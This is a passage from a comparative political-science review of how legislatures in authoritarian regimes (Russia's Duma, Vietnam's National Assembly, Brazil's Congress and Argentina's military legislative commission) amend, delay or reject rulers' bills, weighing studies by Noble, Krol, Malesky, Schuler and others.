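| Amount of debate on the Duma floor | 27% more change | No significant effect |

Longer drafts also changed more in both periods. The results for debate fit poorly with co-optation and information theory, which both predict that legislators' efforts matter. They fit Noble's theory better, because ministries can spend months arguing over a bill while Duma members say almost nothing about it in public.

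This evidence is only suggestive. The estimated effect of debate is smaller in the later period but also much less precise, so the figures do not clearly rule out an effect as large as before. Deputies may also have worked in committees, which the transcripts do not cover, as Noble acknowledges. The link with time could be reversed, since rewriting a bill may make it take longer.

### Do deputies have influence of their own?

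*Legislators and Parties in Authoritarian Systems* (Krol 2015) argues that deputies do influence government bills, at least if they belong to the right party. Krol argues that a party group rewards loyal deputies by supporting the changes they want, so deputies can get something from the leadership by obeying it. Krol looked at 4,364 amendments to government bills that the Duma's own bulletin had marked as important. The approval rate below is the share of amendments that passed.

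| Sponsor | 2003–2007 | 2007–2011 | From 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Russia deputies | 95.1% | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| Communist deputies | 41.8% | 41.9% | 55.4% |
| Liberal Democratic deputies | 94.1% | 79% | 82.8% |
| A Just Russia deputies (earlier Rodina) | 52.9% | 66.6% | 33.6% |
| The government | 96.1% | 100% | 100% |

The Liberal Democrats, a nationalist party that rarely opposes the government, did well partly because they often co-sponsored amendments with United Russia. Krol also found that United Russia's deputies were much more likely to back an amendment if a fellow party member had sponsored it, even after accounting for support from other parties.

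This clearly shows that United Russia decided which amendments passed, but it is much weaker evidence that its deputies decided their content. Krol concedes that the records do not show whom a sponsor was acting for, but thinks this is less of a problem in Russia because the government can propose legislation openly. Noble's evidence suggests that the problem is serious. Ministries have good reasons to act through deputies, and a senior committee official told him that the government sometimes instructs committees to insert amendments under deputies' names. If deputies are mostly submitting text for the executive, a success rate of 99 percent is about what one would expect.

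Committees may have little choice about which amendments to recommend either. Gennady Gudkov, an opposition deputy, said that when his committee met to discuss a bill on the police, someone had already sorted the amendments into approved and rejected. The chairman said he had worked this out with the Kremlin and the government.

The political scientist Paul Chaisty, whom Krol and Noble both cite, found that parties generally had little influence on government policy between 1994 and 2004. But he also described Duma committees as places where the interests of particular industries gather. Those industries could well have influence that can't be seen from party labels or ministry names. Noble suggests that lobbyists may have been behind the tin tax break and three similar bills. Business as a whole seems to have had less success. The head of the main industrialists' union complained to Putin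 that after officials had discussed a bill with business, it often changed significantly at second reading.

The best way to settle the disagreement would be to find out from drafts, letters or staff interviews who wrote the amendments. Without that evidence, the most useful cases would be amendments that passed despite opposition from the Kremlin and every interested ministry. Noble's theory predicts almost none, while Krol's should predict at least a few. Researchers could also compare bills on which ministries agreed with bills on which they were divided. If deputies mainly carry messages for ministries, they should propose far fewer successful changes when the executive is united.

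The cases Noble traced suggest that deputies have a little influence, mostly over how to achieve a policy's goal. In 2010 the government wanted to lower taxes on charities by changing the Civil Code's definition of a donation. A Duma committee shared the goal but objected that this change could create legal obligations for volunteers, and it proposed changing the Tax Code instead. The government withdrew its bill, and the committee's solution became law through a different bill.

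### The Duma since 2016

Vyacheslav Volodin, who had managed the Duma from the president's staff, became its speaker in October 2016. He cracked down on absent deputies, criticized ministers in public and tried to filter bills before anyone introduced them. Noble describes how these efforts were working around the end of 2019 in *Volodin's Duma*. Volodin complained that ministries used the Duma to continue their disputes and that the government added unrelated amendments at second reading, but both practices persisted.

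One dispute that year concerned a finance ministry bill to make Promsvyazbank the main bank for the arms industry. Putin had ordered the bill, but the defence ministry and Rostec, a large state corporation, resisted it in the Duma. Newspapers reported surprising criticism from deputies, which Noble attributes to these outside interests. He doubts that the resistance was defiance of Putin, because Putin takes positions on too many subjects to care equally about all of them. When the Kremlin clearly wanted something, the Duma acted quickly. In early 2019, a presidential bill on organized crime went from first to third reading in three weeks, with no votes against.

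Noble suspects that Volodin did not really want the disputes to stop, because they gave him information about the elite and a chance to mediate. The Duma's greater importance depended heavily on him personally, and ordinary deputies gained much less.

Filtering makes the Duma's record harder to interpret. Suppose a ministry has to settle a dispute before its bill can enter the Duma, and makes the same concessions that an amendment would have forced there. The bill then passes faster and with less change, but the ministry is just as constrained. A fall in amendments after 2016 could therefore mean that disputes had become rarer or that they had moved to an earlier stage. Researchers would need the drafts from before the filtering to tell which.

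It is unclear whether amendments and delays have declined, because Noble's figures on text change stop in 2013 and Krol's on amendments stop by 2015, well before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The war has probably made it riskier to obstruct a bill that Putin cares about. But it has also given ministries more reason to fight over money, so disputes about ordinary economic bills may well have continued. In the earlier period, bills changed more on average as Russia became more authoritarian, so we can't assume a decline since then.

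The best-known wartime law also shows how badly these measures can mislead. On 4 March 2022 the Duma voted to punish "false information" about the army with up to 15 years in prison, and Putin signed the law the same day. Deputies had added the new offence to a bill about foreign sanctions that had been waiting since 2018. The offence went through in days, and nothing suggests that anyone in the Duma tried to stop it. Yet by these measures the law was a heavily amended bill that took almost four years to pass, much like the treason bill.

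Voters elected a new Duma in September 2026. The executive bills in Noble's data took an average of 233 days from introduction to publication as laws, so there will not be much of a record to compare with his until well into 2027.

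## Vietnam's National Assembly

Vietnam is a one-party state like China, but its National Assembly is more active in public than China's. Delegates question ministers on live television twice a year and rate senior officials in a confidence vote every few years. In June 2010 they refused to approve the prime minister's plan for a $56 billion high-speed railway. Of the assemblies without opposition parties, Vietnam's therefore seems the most likely to constrain its ruler.

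### How delegates came to question ministers

The assembly had little influence on policy in the years after reunified Vietnam held its first election in 1976. According to *Nodding or Needling* (Malesky and Schuler 2010), it became more active after the constitution of 1992, which came six years after the Communist Party began its market reforms. Delegates began questioning ministers twice a year, and television began showing the sessions in the 1990s. In 2002 the assembly decided that at least a quarter of its members must serve full-time. The others come to Hanoi only when it meets.

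The questions have occasionally hurt ministers. Transport minister Dao Dinh Binh resigned after failing to defend his role in a corruption scandal. But by 2010 the assembly had never vetoed a law and had rejected only two of the party's nominees for ministerial or leadership posts.

In *United Front*, his later book on the subject, Schuler argues that opponents of economic reform did more than the reformers to make the assembly livelier. Party officials who disliked the market reforms wanted a public place to challenge the reformers running the government. Later, party leaders found that the assembly could shift blame for failures from the party to the government. Schuler finds that these leaders supported giving the assembly more staff, televising the questions and holding regular confidence votes.

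The best-known demand for a confidence vote came in November 2010, after the press revealed that Vinashin, a state-owned shipbuilder, had debts of more than $4 billion. Nguyen Minh Thuyet, a delegate, asked on live television for a vote on the prime minister, Nguyen Tan Dung. Nobody punished Thuyet, and Dung kept his job. Since 2013 delegates have periodically rated senior officials as deserving high confidence, confidence or low confidence. A bad rating embarrasses an official but does not by itself remove him from office.

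In Vietnam's 2007 National Assembly election, 876 candidates ran for 493 seats. Party, state and military bodies in Hanoi nominated 165 of them, and provincial election boards nominated the other 711. Central nominees run in provinces that many of them have never visited, usually against weaker opponents. Voters in each district choose two or three people from a list of four to six, so some candidates lose, including 12 central nominees in 2007. But the party vets everyone on the list and does not let candidates campaign. More than 90 percent of the delegates elected in 2007 were party members.

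### Who criticised ministers

Malesky and Schuler read the transcripts of four question sessions held after that election. Delegates asked 776 questions, but two thirds of the delegates asked none. Malesky and Schuler classed 31 percent of the questions as critical, meaning that they passed a negative judgment on the performance of a minister, a ministry or the national government. Le Nhu Tien, for example, told the planning minister that only 20 percent of 13,474 state-funded projects were complete and that the rest were causing "loss, waste and debt". As a check, four journalists who cover the assembly rated every question on a four-point scale.

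The table gives the study's estimates for each type of delegate, after allowing for differences in age, education, career and province.

| Type of delegate | Number | Questions per delegate | Critical share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local nominee, full-time | 67 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Local nominee, part-time | 273 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Central nominee, full-time | 73 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Central nominee, part-time | 80 | 0.9 | 10% |

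Full-time local delegates run an office in their province, where they receive petitions. Full-time central delegates mostly work on committees in Hanoi, and their careers depend on the leaders who nominated them. Delegates from provinces that relied heavily on money from Hanoi were less critical. Delegates who had won narrowly were more critical, although the journalists' ratings did not confirm this.

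The 26 percent figure includes delegates who never spoke, whom the study gave a score of zero. When the researchers left these delegates out, the difference between full-time local delegates and the others was no longer statistically significant. So full-time local delegates clearly spoke more, but the evidence that they asked harsher questions when they did is weaker.

Malesky and Schuler argue that their results support co-optation theory. People outside the central leadership win seats and speak up for their provinces or professions, while the leaders control how many such people get in. If the critics go too far, the silent majority can outvote them. In 2008 many delegates strongly criticised a plan to merge Ha Tay province into Hanoi, and the leadership relied on the silent delegates to pass it.

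This shows that the party gave some outsiders a voice, but co-optation also requires giving them something they want, and the evidence for that is thinner. In June 2009 delegates pressed a deputy prime minister about a decision to let a Chinese company mine bauxite, and the party then agreed to send the assembly regular written reports. This was a small concession, and the pressure for it did not come only from delegates, since the war hero General Vo Nguyen Giap had also protested against the mine. Many of the local delegates were also provincial officials, so the party may have been managing its own provinces more than winning over an opposition.

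### The publicity experiment

Foreign donors have paid for many projects to make authoritarian parliaments more transparent, in the hope that publicity will make legislators do a better job. Malesky, Schuler and Tran tested this in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), working with VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper. They excluded members of the party's Politburo, then randomly chose 144 delegates to receive publicity and used another 318 as the control group. They balanced the groups by who had nominated the delegates, whether they worked full-time, whether they were over 65 and how many questions they had asked before.

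From January to May 2010, the newspaper introduced two delegates a day, giving each a web page with photographs, news and a biography. It offered all of them interviews, and 59 accepted. Just before the assembly met, it delivered a letter to each of the 144 saying it would publish their speeches and questions for voters to see. It updated the pages daily during the session. Each page had a scorecard showing how often the delegate had spoken, how many of the delegate's questions were critical, how many concerned constituents' interests, and how these figures compared with other delegates'. The pages averaged about 6,300 views per delegate.

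The researchers compared how much each delegate's behaviour had changed since the previous session. On average, publicity had no detectable effect. Publicised delegates increased their questions by 0.02 each more than the control group did (standard error 0.15), and the share of their questions that were critical rose by 0.9 percentage points more (standard error 1.8).

The results looked different when the researchers allowed for internet use, since a web page puts little pressure on a delegate whose province is mostly offline. Their measure was the number of internet subscriptions per 100 residents, which ranged from 0.2 in one rural province to 8.6 in Hanoi. If *s* is this number, the estimated effects of publicity were:

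- Questions per delegate: 0.27 − 0.18*s*
- Critical share of questions, in percentage points: 2.8 − 1.9*s*

When *s* is 8, roughly the level in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, publicity reduces the number of questions a delegate asks by about one and the share of those questions that are critical by about 12 percentage points. The effects were smaller when the baseline was all five earlier sessions instead of only the last one.

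The same formulas give an effect of zero when *s* is about 1.5, and a positive effect below that. The average delegate came from a province where *s* was about 1.3. In *Sunshine works*, a World Bank paper, Anderson (2013) therefore argues that the experiment's published conclusion is wrong. The experiment's own results predict that publicity increases participation in the conditions where more than 80 percent of delegates worked, although the increase is not statistically significant. Anderson also objects that the two groups differed from the start. For instance, 64 percent of the publicised delegates were men, compared with 74 percent of the control group.

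Anderson is right that the experiment does not show that publicity silences delegates in general. The fall in the big cities is still hard to dismiss, because the delegates there who got a web page were chosen at random. But internet access was not randomly assigned to provinces, so something else about the most connected ones may explain why publicity had a different effect there. For example, the party chiefs of Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City sit on the Politburo and may keep a closer watch on what their delegates say.

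The publicised delegates from well-connected provinces spoke more in debates on bills, where delegates comment on the details of a draft and no minister has to answer. They seem to have shifted to this safer work.

### What happened to the publicised delegates

In the 2011 election, the publicised delegates were 9.5 percentage points less likely than the control group to be renominated. The gap is large, given that only about 36 percent of delegates ran again, but it was only marginally significant. It was no larger for delegates who had asked more questions. If the gap was not due to chance, the people who chose the candidates may have disliked the attention more than anything the delegates had said.

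The evidence that leaders punished outspoken delegates comes from the 166 who ran again. Among the publicised delegates, those who asked more questions tended to face harder districts, win fewer votes and have less chance of promotion. In the control group, delegates who asked more questions got slightly easier districts and more votes. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters caused this. Turnout, spoiled ballots and confidence in the assembly were about the same in both groups' districts. They warn that this part of the study is tentative because delegates chose how much to speak, and those who expected punishment had presumably already kept quiet.

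### Why publicity could reduce criticism

A legislator in a democracy may win votes by embarrassing a minister, but a Vietnamese delegate depends much more on the officials who control nominations and promotions. According to Malesky and colleagues, these officials want to hear about problems in the provinces but also want the public to think that the assembly and the leadership agree. A complaint that few people notice informs the officials and does little harm to that appearance of agreement. If the public can follow the complaint, it may look like a split in the regime or encourage other people to complain, so a careful delegate does not raise it.

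The website's scorecards let anyone look up a delegate and see how often he had criticised the government. This had been hard to find out, even though the question sessions were already on television. Most viewers saw only highlights, and officials told journalists each week which stories they could not cover. The official transcripts were hard to find and ran to 200 pages or more.

A later experiment supports the idea that publicity was the problem, not contact with public opinion. Todd, Malesky and colleagues briefed one group of delegates on what people in their province thought, a second on what local firms wanted, and a third only on the party's objectives (*Testing legislator responsiveness to citizens and firms in single-party regimes*, 2021). In the 2018 session, delegates briefed on citizens' views prepared more for debates and were more likely to speak than those briefed only on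 the party's objectives. It is less clear that the content of their speeches changed. The researchers could not test whether the briefings changed any votes, because the assembly does not publish individual votes.

### Schuler's sceptical account

Schuler argues in *United Front* that the assembly's main purpose is to make the party look strong and legitimate. Near-universal turnout and near-unanimous votes, even on controversial laws, suggest to the public that resistance would be pointless or that the party has broad support. An assembly that checked the leaders or told them unwelcome things in public would spoil this effect. Leaders who want information can get it more safely from petitions, online comments or the press.

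Schuler argues that party leaders allow criticism of ministers because Vietnam's party leaves the government in real charge of some areas of policy. When something goes wrong in those areas, party leaders can let delegates attack the government and damage a rival without damaging the party. In China, he argues, party and government are too closely joined for this to work.

To test the argument, Schuler compared data on public opinion with an automated analysis of what delegates said. The assembly debated controversial subjects when the government was responsible for them, but not when the party was. In his online survey experiment, learning about the assembly's activities made people think better of it and support the party more.

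These results fit Schuler's theory, but the first also fits a simpler one, that delegates may choose to criticise the government because they know criticising the party is dangerous. In that case, they would be expressing their own opinions within limits. Schuler instead concludes from specific debates, including the one on Vinashin, that party leaders mobilised delegates to attack the government. Under both explanations, delegates constrain the government much more than they constrain the party leadership.

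His account is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the publicity experiment he helped run. If party leaders want the public to see delegates blaming ministers, delegates whose questions are publicised should not have to fear asking critical ones. Perhaps the leaders want to choose which ministers are blamed, which is harder when a scorecard publicises every critical question.

### The railway vote of 2010

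The railway is a better test of his theory than the question sessions, because delegates had to make a decision. The government wanted a 1,570-kilometre line from Hanoi to Ho Chi Minh City that would cut the journey from almost two days to less than six hours. The price was about half of Vietnam's GDP at the time, according to the Singapore research institute ISEAS (2018).

Delegates had good reasons to hesitate. DTiNews reported that critics worried about the national debt, which already exceeded 47 percent of GDP, the 30-year construction period and the plan to rely mostly on foreign aid loans. The assembly's Economic Committee estimated that the investment would take at least 45 years to pay back, according to VUFO-NGO Resource Centre's *World Bank Will Not Fund Vietnam $56B Railway Project*. In the same report, Martin Rama of the World Bank said Vietnam should build other infrastructure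 first.

The vote came on 19 June, the last day of the session in which VietnamNet was publishing its scorecards. Báo Bình Dương's *National Assembly rejects express railway project* (2010) reported that delegates voted on two versions of the plan and neither won more than half the votes. This may be why the published counts differ slightly. Malesky and colleagues give 38 percent in favour, 42 percent against and 20 percent abstaining, while The Hanoist's *Vietnam’s gravy train derailed* (2010) gives 157 votes for and 178 against. The Vietnam scholar Ben Kerkvliet said in Viet Tan's *Vietnam legislature evolving, but still communist* (2010) that, as far as he knew, the assembly had never before refused a high-profile government project.

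It is not clear that the party leadership lost. According to ISEAS (2024), the Politburo and the party's Central Committee had both approved the railway. If they were determined to build it, the assembly constrained the rulers themselves, which the full Chinese congress is not known to have done in any vote. But some members of the two bodies may have approved the railway without caring much about it. Two years earlier, the leadership had pushed the Hanoi merger through the same assembly despite strong objections. The railway would have passed if the leaders had persuaded two thirds of the abstainers. Most delegates belonged to the party, so the leaders probably did not try very hard.

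They may have been divided. The Hanoist, a commentator, saw the vote as a sign of a growing rift in the regime, and the timing makes this plausible. A party congress was due in early 2011, and politicians were competing for posts. The assembly's chairman, Nguyen Phu Trong, became party leader at that congress, and Thuyet's attack on the prime minister came less than five months after the railway vote. But none of this shows that Trong or anyone else organised the defeat. In his closing speech, Trong said the project was large and significant and the assembly had considered it seriously.

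Most likely, many delegates sincerely thought the railway too expensive, and a divided or half-hearted leadership let them say so. If so, the vote constrained the prime minister more than the party. But Schuler describes the prime minister as the party's second-highest-ranking member, so he was part of the leadership himself. The vote also fits poorly with the theory that the assembly exists to display unity. The party had reason to let delegates blame the government for a bad idea, but less reason if the Politburo had already approved it.

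The refusal changed what the government did next. DTiNews reported that the government accepted Japanese help to study shorter lines, as the assembly had suggested. By 2018 the transport ministry was again preparing a proposal for the whole route. The vote was probably not the only reason for the long delay, since the government would have struggled to pay for the railway even with the assembly's approval.

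### Approval in 2024

The assembly approved a new version by a large majority in November 2024. IEA's *Viet Nam's High-Speed Train Investment Project* (2025) gives the price as $67 billion and the completion date as 2035. The line will cross 20 provinces.

The new railway cost more in dollars but less relative to Vietnam's economy. Annual GDP had grown to more than $400 billion, so the price was less than a fifth of GDP, compared with about half in 2010. A delegate who had voted no in 2010 because of the debt could reasonably vote yes in 2024.

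Politics had changed too. Dung left office in 2016, and the party took more direct control of the government. From 2018, Trong was both party leader and president for more than two years. Schuler expected such changes to make the assembly less important, because criticism of the government is less useful to party leaders when they run it themselves. The 2024 vote fits this prediction, but it would also make sense if the assembly had originally objected mainly to the cost.

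### 2025 and 2026

A comparison with the Hanoi merger gives better evidence that delegates have become more compliant. In 2008 many delegates openly criticised the merger plan, which abolished one province. In June 2025 the assembly cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34 with almost no votes against, then unanimously amended the constitution to remove the district level of government. These changes took jobs and status away from the provincial officials who fill many of the assembly's seats. Some of these officials surely had doubts, so their votes probably reflect the party's discipline more than their opinion of the plan.

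Vietnam elected a new assembly in 2026. According to Asia Times, the real contest for seats took place months earlier, when the Fatherland Front, the party's umbrella body for social organisations, settled the list of candidates in three rounds of consultation. Party leaders had also effectively decided who would fill the top state posts, including prime minister, and left the new assembly to make the appointments official.

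## Legislatures under military rule in Brazil and Argentina

The generals who seized power in Brazil in 1964 kept its elected Congress. In December 1968 the lower house rejected a demand that was important to them, and they shut Congress the next day. The officers who took over Argentina in 1976 had no elected Congress and gave its work to a commission of fellow officers. The commission changed or stopped government bills for more than seven years without the regime closing it.

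### The vote of December 1968

Brazil's military government abolished the existing parties in 1965 and created two new ones, ARENA to support it and the MDB to oppose it. According to the political scientist Scott Desposato, a general explained that ARENA's job was always to win and the MDB's was always to lose. Deputies knew that defiance was dangerous, because in 1966 combat troops had closed Congress for a month and the president had removed six deputies (Desposato 2001, *Legislative Politics in Authoritarian Brazil*).

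In September 1968, a few days after security forces arrested dozens of students, the MDB deputy Márcio Moreira Alves asked in the Chamber when the army would stop being "a nest of torturers". He also suggested that Brazilians boycott the Independence Day celebrations and that women avoid soldiers until democracy returned. The armed forces took this as an insult and demanded that the Chamber lift his immunity so he could stand trial.

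On 12 December the Chamber refused, by 216 votes to 141. Press' *Military Alert In Brazil* (1968), a newspaper report from the following day, put the government's strength at 281 deputies and the opposition's at 128. The 216 votes came from 122 MDB deputies and 94 ARENA deputies. Government leaders had expected only about 50 defections. If the other 44 defectors had voted as told, the government would have had 185 votes to 172. So this looks like another of the misjudgements that Saiegh describes.

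In his speech before the vote, Moreira Alves (2000) told the deputies that the cause went beyond him and the parties and concerned the freedom to speak one's mind in the Chamber. ARENA deputies stood to lose the same immunity, which probably helps explain why so many of them sided with him.

The government replied on 13 December with a decree, *Ato Institucional Nº 5* (Presidência da República, 1968), which kept the constitution in force but allowed the president to cancel any elected politician's mandate and suspend any citizen's political rights for ten years. He no longer needed the Chamber's consent to punish Moreira Alves, so the deputies' refusal held him back for one day.

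The vote may not have been the only reason for the crackdown. Student protests and strikes had been spreading for months, and the intelligence service was warning that a counter-revolution was under way. The deputies also could not have been sure what would follow, since the same newspaper reported widespread disagreement within the government and the military that night about how to respond.

### What later deputies could learn

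By the time Congress next voted, in 1969, the president had removed 92 deputies. Thirty of them belonged to ARENA, the government's party. Neither membership of that party nor being part of a majority protected deputies from removal.

Deputies could also see that the government remembered how they had behaved. Desposato notes that ARENA deputies who had voted earlier in 1968 for an amnesty for student and worker protesters were among the first to lose their seats. The secret minutes of the Conselho de Segurança Nacional (1968), the president's security council, include extracts from politicians' files. One file quotes a speech in favour of the amnesty and lists the request to prosecute Moreira Alves.

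Desposato collected roll-call votes on which the military and an important group of civilians disagreed, and added two votes that Congress held right after crackdowns. The table gives most of his results. "Against" means against the military's position, so a vote for the amnesty counts as "against".

| Vote | Government party: with the military | Government party: abstained or absent | Government party: against | Opposition: against |
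|---|---|---|---|---|
| New constitution, 1966 | 95% | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Decree cutting towns' tax revenue, 1967 | 44% | 34% | 22% | 67% |
| Amnesty for protesters, 1968 | 67% | 19% | 14% | 88% |
| General Médici as president, 1969 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Decree limiting pay rises, 1983 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 90% |
| More federal money for states and towns, 1983 | 0% | 12% | 88% | 87% |
| Direct presidential elections, 1984 | 26% | 51% | 22% | 87% |
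| Choice of president, 1985 | 50% | 8% | 42% | 81% |

In 1969 Médici's approval rate, measured as the share of votes cast that were in his favour, was 100 percent, but every opposition deputy who still had a seat abstained or stayed away. The president had already removed many of the most likely dissenters, and the rest had not become supporters of the regime. They presumably thought that not voting was the most opposition they could safely show.

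The 1967 decree, which reduced the share of fuel taxes that went to towns and cities, shows that deputies could sometimes win. Such decrees became law after 45 days unless Congress rejected them, and ARENA's leaders could usually prevent a vote. This time Congress did vote, and it constrained the ruler by rejecting the decree. He did not close Congress in response.

Desposato explains these choices by assuming that deputies voted to protect their careers, weighing their constituents' anger against the military's likely response. His estimates imply that when purges were a serious risk, the odds of a deputy taking a more rebellious position (abstaining instead of supporting, or opposing instead of abstaining) fell by about 90 percent for government deputies and 70 percent for opposition deputies. The odds of taking a more rebellious position were more than four times as high when a bill affected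 local revenue as when it concerned wages or political freedom. Mayors and local bosses gathered votes for deputies at election time and watched closely what happened to their money.

The deputies with the safest seats were the least likely to rebel, while newcomers and deputies with few votes of their own took more risks. A large personal following was no use to deputies once the president had cancelled their mandates, and those with good careers had more to lose.

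The estimate for purges is less secure than it looks because the two high-risk votes in the statistical test date from the 1960s and the five low-risk votes from 1983 to 1985, and the regime became much less popular in between. Desposato tries to separate the effect of purge risk from that of the regime's unpopularity by comparing votes on local revenue, since local bosses wanted federal money just as much in 1967 as in 1983. Defections in the government party rose from 22 percent in 1967 to 88 percent in 1983. This supports his argument, but deputies in 1983 could also see that the generals might soon leave power.

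Deputies had more influence over ordinary bills than these votes suggest. Simison (2023), in *Legislaturas y disputa por las políticas públicas en dictadura y democracia*, finds that they proposed changes to 43 percent of the executive's bills. Opposition members made up 32 percent of the deputies whose changes the Chamber accepted. In 1974 the government sent Congress a bill to combine Brazil's scattered rent laws, expecting little trouble. The deputies spent almost five years on it, although for most of that time the president could have dismissed any of them. He probably cared less about rents than about insults to the army, and he could also bypass Congress by issuing decree-laws. Over the whole dictatorship, presidents issued about 118 decree-laws for every 100 of their own bills that Congress discussed.

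### Argentina's commission of officers

Argentina's officers designed their regime to prevent one man from taking control. A junta of the army, navy and air force commanders held supreme power and could appoint or remove the president only unanimously. The three services divided the ministries and provincial governorships among themselves. They also created the Legislative Advisory Commission (CAL, from its Spanish initials). Each service sent three senior officers to the commission, and mid-ranking officers staffed its eight subcommittees.

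Despite its name, the commission did more than advise. *Una dictadura sin centro* (Bonvecchi and Simison 2017) describes the procedure using the commission's archives, which contain a file on every bill from April 1976 to December 1983. The president could not make laws by decree, so all bills had to go through the commission. It sent minor ones straight on for approval. A subcommittee studied each important bill for up to 30 days, and the nine senior officers then had up to 40 days to recommend approval, changes or rejection. A service that disagreed could prolong the process. If the president rejected the commission's advice, the junta decided.

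Simison compares what happened to the executive's bills in the two countries.

| Share of the executive's bills | Argentina, 1976–1983 | Brazil, 1964–1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not become law | 23% | 8% |
| Legislature explicitly rejected | 3% | 1.35% |
| Legislators proposed changes | 49% | 43% |

Bonvecchi and Simison call the 23 percent a rejection rate and compare it with an average of 8 percent for authoritarian regimes. But the 23 percent covers every bill that did not become law, including those the commission returned, asked the government to withdraw or never classified. Some of these may have failed because nobody wanted them any more, as happened to many of the Russian bills Noble traced. The commission therefore stopped somewhere between 3 and 23 percent of bills.

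The commission objected most often to bills that involved money. It recommended rejecting 16 percent of the important bills that reached its budget subcommittee and passing the rest, four fifths of them with changes. The junta accepted 82 percent of the commission's recommendations on important bills of all kinds. That rate is weaker evidence of the commission's own strength than it seems, because the commanders on the junta had appointed the commission's members and could tell them what to object to.

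Particular laws provide better evidence. In March 1979 the government of the president, General Jorge Videla, proposed changing how the national government shared tax revenue with the provinces. The governors, also officers, complained to the commission in letters and meetings. The commission rejected a crucial part of the bill, and Bonvecchi and Simison report that the final law differed significantly from the government's version. In their book, they credit the air force with using the commission to turn a revenue-sharing bill into a law that did the opposite of what the government had proposed. The files contain the original proposal, the objections and the result.

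The government's economic team also behaved as though the commission mattered. Simison found that the team hurried through a first package of measures in the month after the coup, before the commission existed. A year later, the commission substantially changed a banking law, going against several of the team's intentions. Banks and other businesses had written to the commission and met its members. They would have had little reason to lobby it if only the ministry's opinion counted.

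Tenants had much less access. Soon after the coup, the commission passed a law that ended emergency rent controls and barred the executive from intervening in rents again. It made almost no changes to the bill, and there is no sign in the files that any outside group took part. Brazil's Congress, whose deputies answered to voters that included tenants, had removed a similar ban from its rent bill in 1964, mainly because of pressure from opposition deputies and interest groups.

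The commission also had no say over the regime's worst acts. The junta imposed the main repressive laws before the commission first met, and the commission merely ratified them. The regime killed thousands of people in a campaign of illegal repression that no bill authorized. The junta and the high command made the decision to invade the Falkland Islands in 1982.

Within those limits, the commission constrained President Videla as well as his ministries, since he had backed the economic programme. Whether this counts as a constraint on the ruler depends on who the ruler was. If the ruler was the junta, the commission could delay and annoy it but not overrule it. But no single commander could rule through the junta, and the commission gave each commander a regular way to block the other two.

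### Why the officers' objections held

Members of the commission had no formal independence, since the head of each service could replace his own delegates at any time. However, an army president could not dismiss a navy officer. Each service was also divided into factions, and Bonvecchi and Simison argue that a commander who purged his delegation risked upsetting the balance among them. If the junta had ignored the commission, the officers who lost out could have blocked later decisions.

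Each service also had its own troops. In Bonvecchi and Simison's theory, factions balance one another only if each is united and has its own resources, so that the others cannot overrule it without risking a forceful response. Power-sharing theory requires that a ruler's allies be able to rebel, and this applies the same condition to lawmaking. An air force delegate could say no because the president had to consider how the air force might respond.

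Novaro (2026), in *Una dictadura sin dictadores*, agrees that the officers kept to their rules but doubts that the factions were strong. He describes weak leaders and officers who changed sides from one issue to the next. Two generals, for example, both wanted talks with civilian politicians but disagreed about the economic programme. In his view, the officers clung to the rules because they feared that their quarrels would otherwise end in open fighting. Brazil's army had firmer commanders and needed such rules less.

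The two accounts differ on how well organized the factions were, but armed force matters in both. Officers who fear a clash have a reason to respect one another's objections, even if no one could win it. Novaro's version may better explain why the arrangement lasted through changes of president and a lost war. It also suggests that the commission's power did not depend on anyone planning to use force.

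### Was it really the troops?

Brazil's deputies had no comparable support. When the president sent them home, no part of the armed forces had a strong enough reason to defend them. This probably explains much of the difference between Brazil and Argentina, but the two regimes differed in other ways too.

The most obvious difference is decree power. A Brazilian president could decree a measure that Congress might refuse, so the bills he did send were presumably easier to pass. This alone could account for some of the gap between 8 and 23 percent. But decree power is hard to separate from the balance of force, because Argentina's armed services withheld it from the president to stop one man from ruling alone. Rules alone also did not protect Brazil's Congress. In December 1968 the Chamber refused to give the government the permission it needed to prosecute a deputy, and the government responded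 by changing the rules.

Perhaps Argentina's officers tolerated objections because they came from fellow officers, whereas Brazil's generals distrusted politicians. In Franco's Spain, however, the Cortes was also full of regime insiders, and it rarely stopped him. Only his own faction was consistently united and had a strong base. Being an insider was therefore not enough to constrain a ruler. But Franco also had wide decree powers, so these three cases can't show how much the rules mattered on their own.

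The subject of the dispute may matter just as much. The regime closed Brazil's Chamber after it protected a man who had insulted the army, but had left it open a year earlier when it rejected a tax decree. Argentina's commission mostly dealt with matters like the tax decree. Nobody knows whether the other services would have accepted an air force veto that protected a critic of the military, because the commission never tried one. The fairest comparison is between economic bills in the two countries, and on those the countries differed only in degree.

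Brazil's Congress in 1983 is the strongest evidence that a legislature can constrain a military ruler without troops of its own. It rejected the decree limiting pay rises and gave states and towns a much larger share of federal revenue, despite heavy government lobbying. No government deputy would argue the military's case on the revenue amendment. The president had lost the powers of Institutional Act No. 5 in 1978, and he removed no deputies in the 1980s. Members became bolder when they expected less punishment, as in the Supreme Soviet in 1988.

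He still had ways to pressure legislators. He won approval for a revised pay decree by giving a small party control of some government jobs, while party leaders threatened to take the seats of members who disobeyed. He also used emergency powers in 1983 to help pass the new pay policy and in 1984 to help defeat a proposal for direct presidential elections (Utzig 2022). But by then, closing Congress would have meant abandoning the gradual return to civilian rule that the generals had begun, while the opposition kept gaining votes.

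The harm a ruler would suffer for overriding an objection, then, was what protected it. Troops could do serious harm, and so could voters and local bosses once the regime needed their cooperation. In 1968 the generals seem to have expected little harm. Pitts argues in *Until the Storm Passes* that they were wrong in the long run, because their treatment of politicians alienated the civilian elite that had helped bring them to power. In January 1985, 42 percent of the government party's deputies voted for the opposition's candidate for president, and he won.

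## What the cases share and what cross-national studies find

Open rejections were rare in all six countries. Changes to bills were much more common, at least in China, Russia, Brazil and Argentina.

| Country | Open rejections | Changes to text | Delay | Constraint on | What backed the objection | What happened to objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1938–1988 | None | Some in budgets, origin disputed | None known | Ministries, if anyone | Party leaders | Almost nobody objected before 1988 |
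| China | One bill, in the Standing Committee | Common, sometimes large | 48% of laws late | Mostly ministries | Rival ministries, public anger | Party chose later delegates more for loyalty |
| Russia under Putin | One clear defeat, 2008–2013 | Common | Months, sometimes years | Ministries | Rival ministries, president's staff | No known punishment of ministries |
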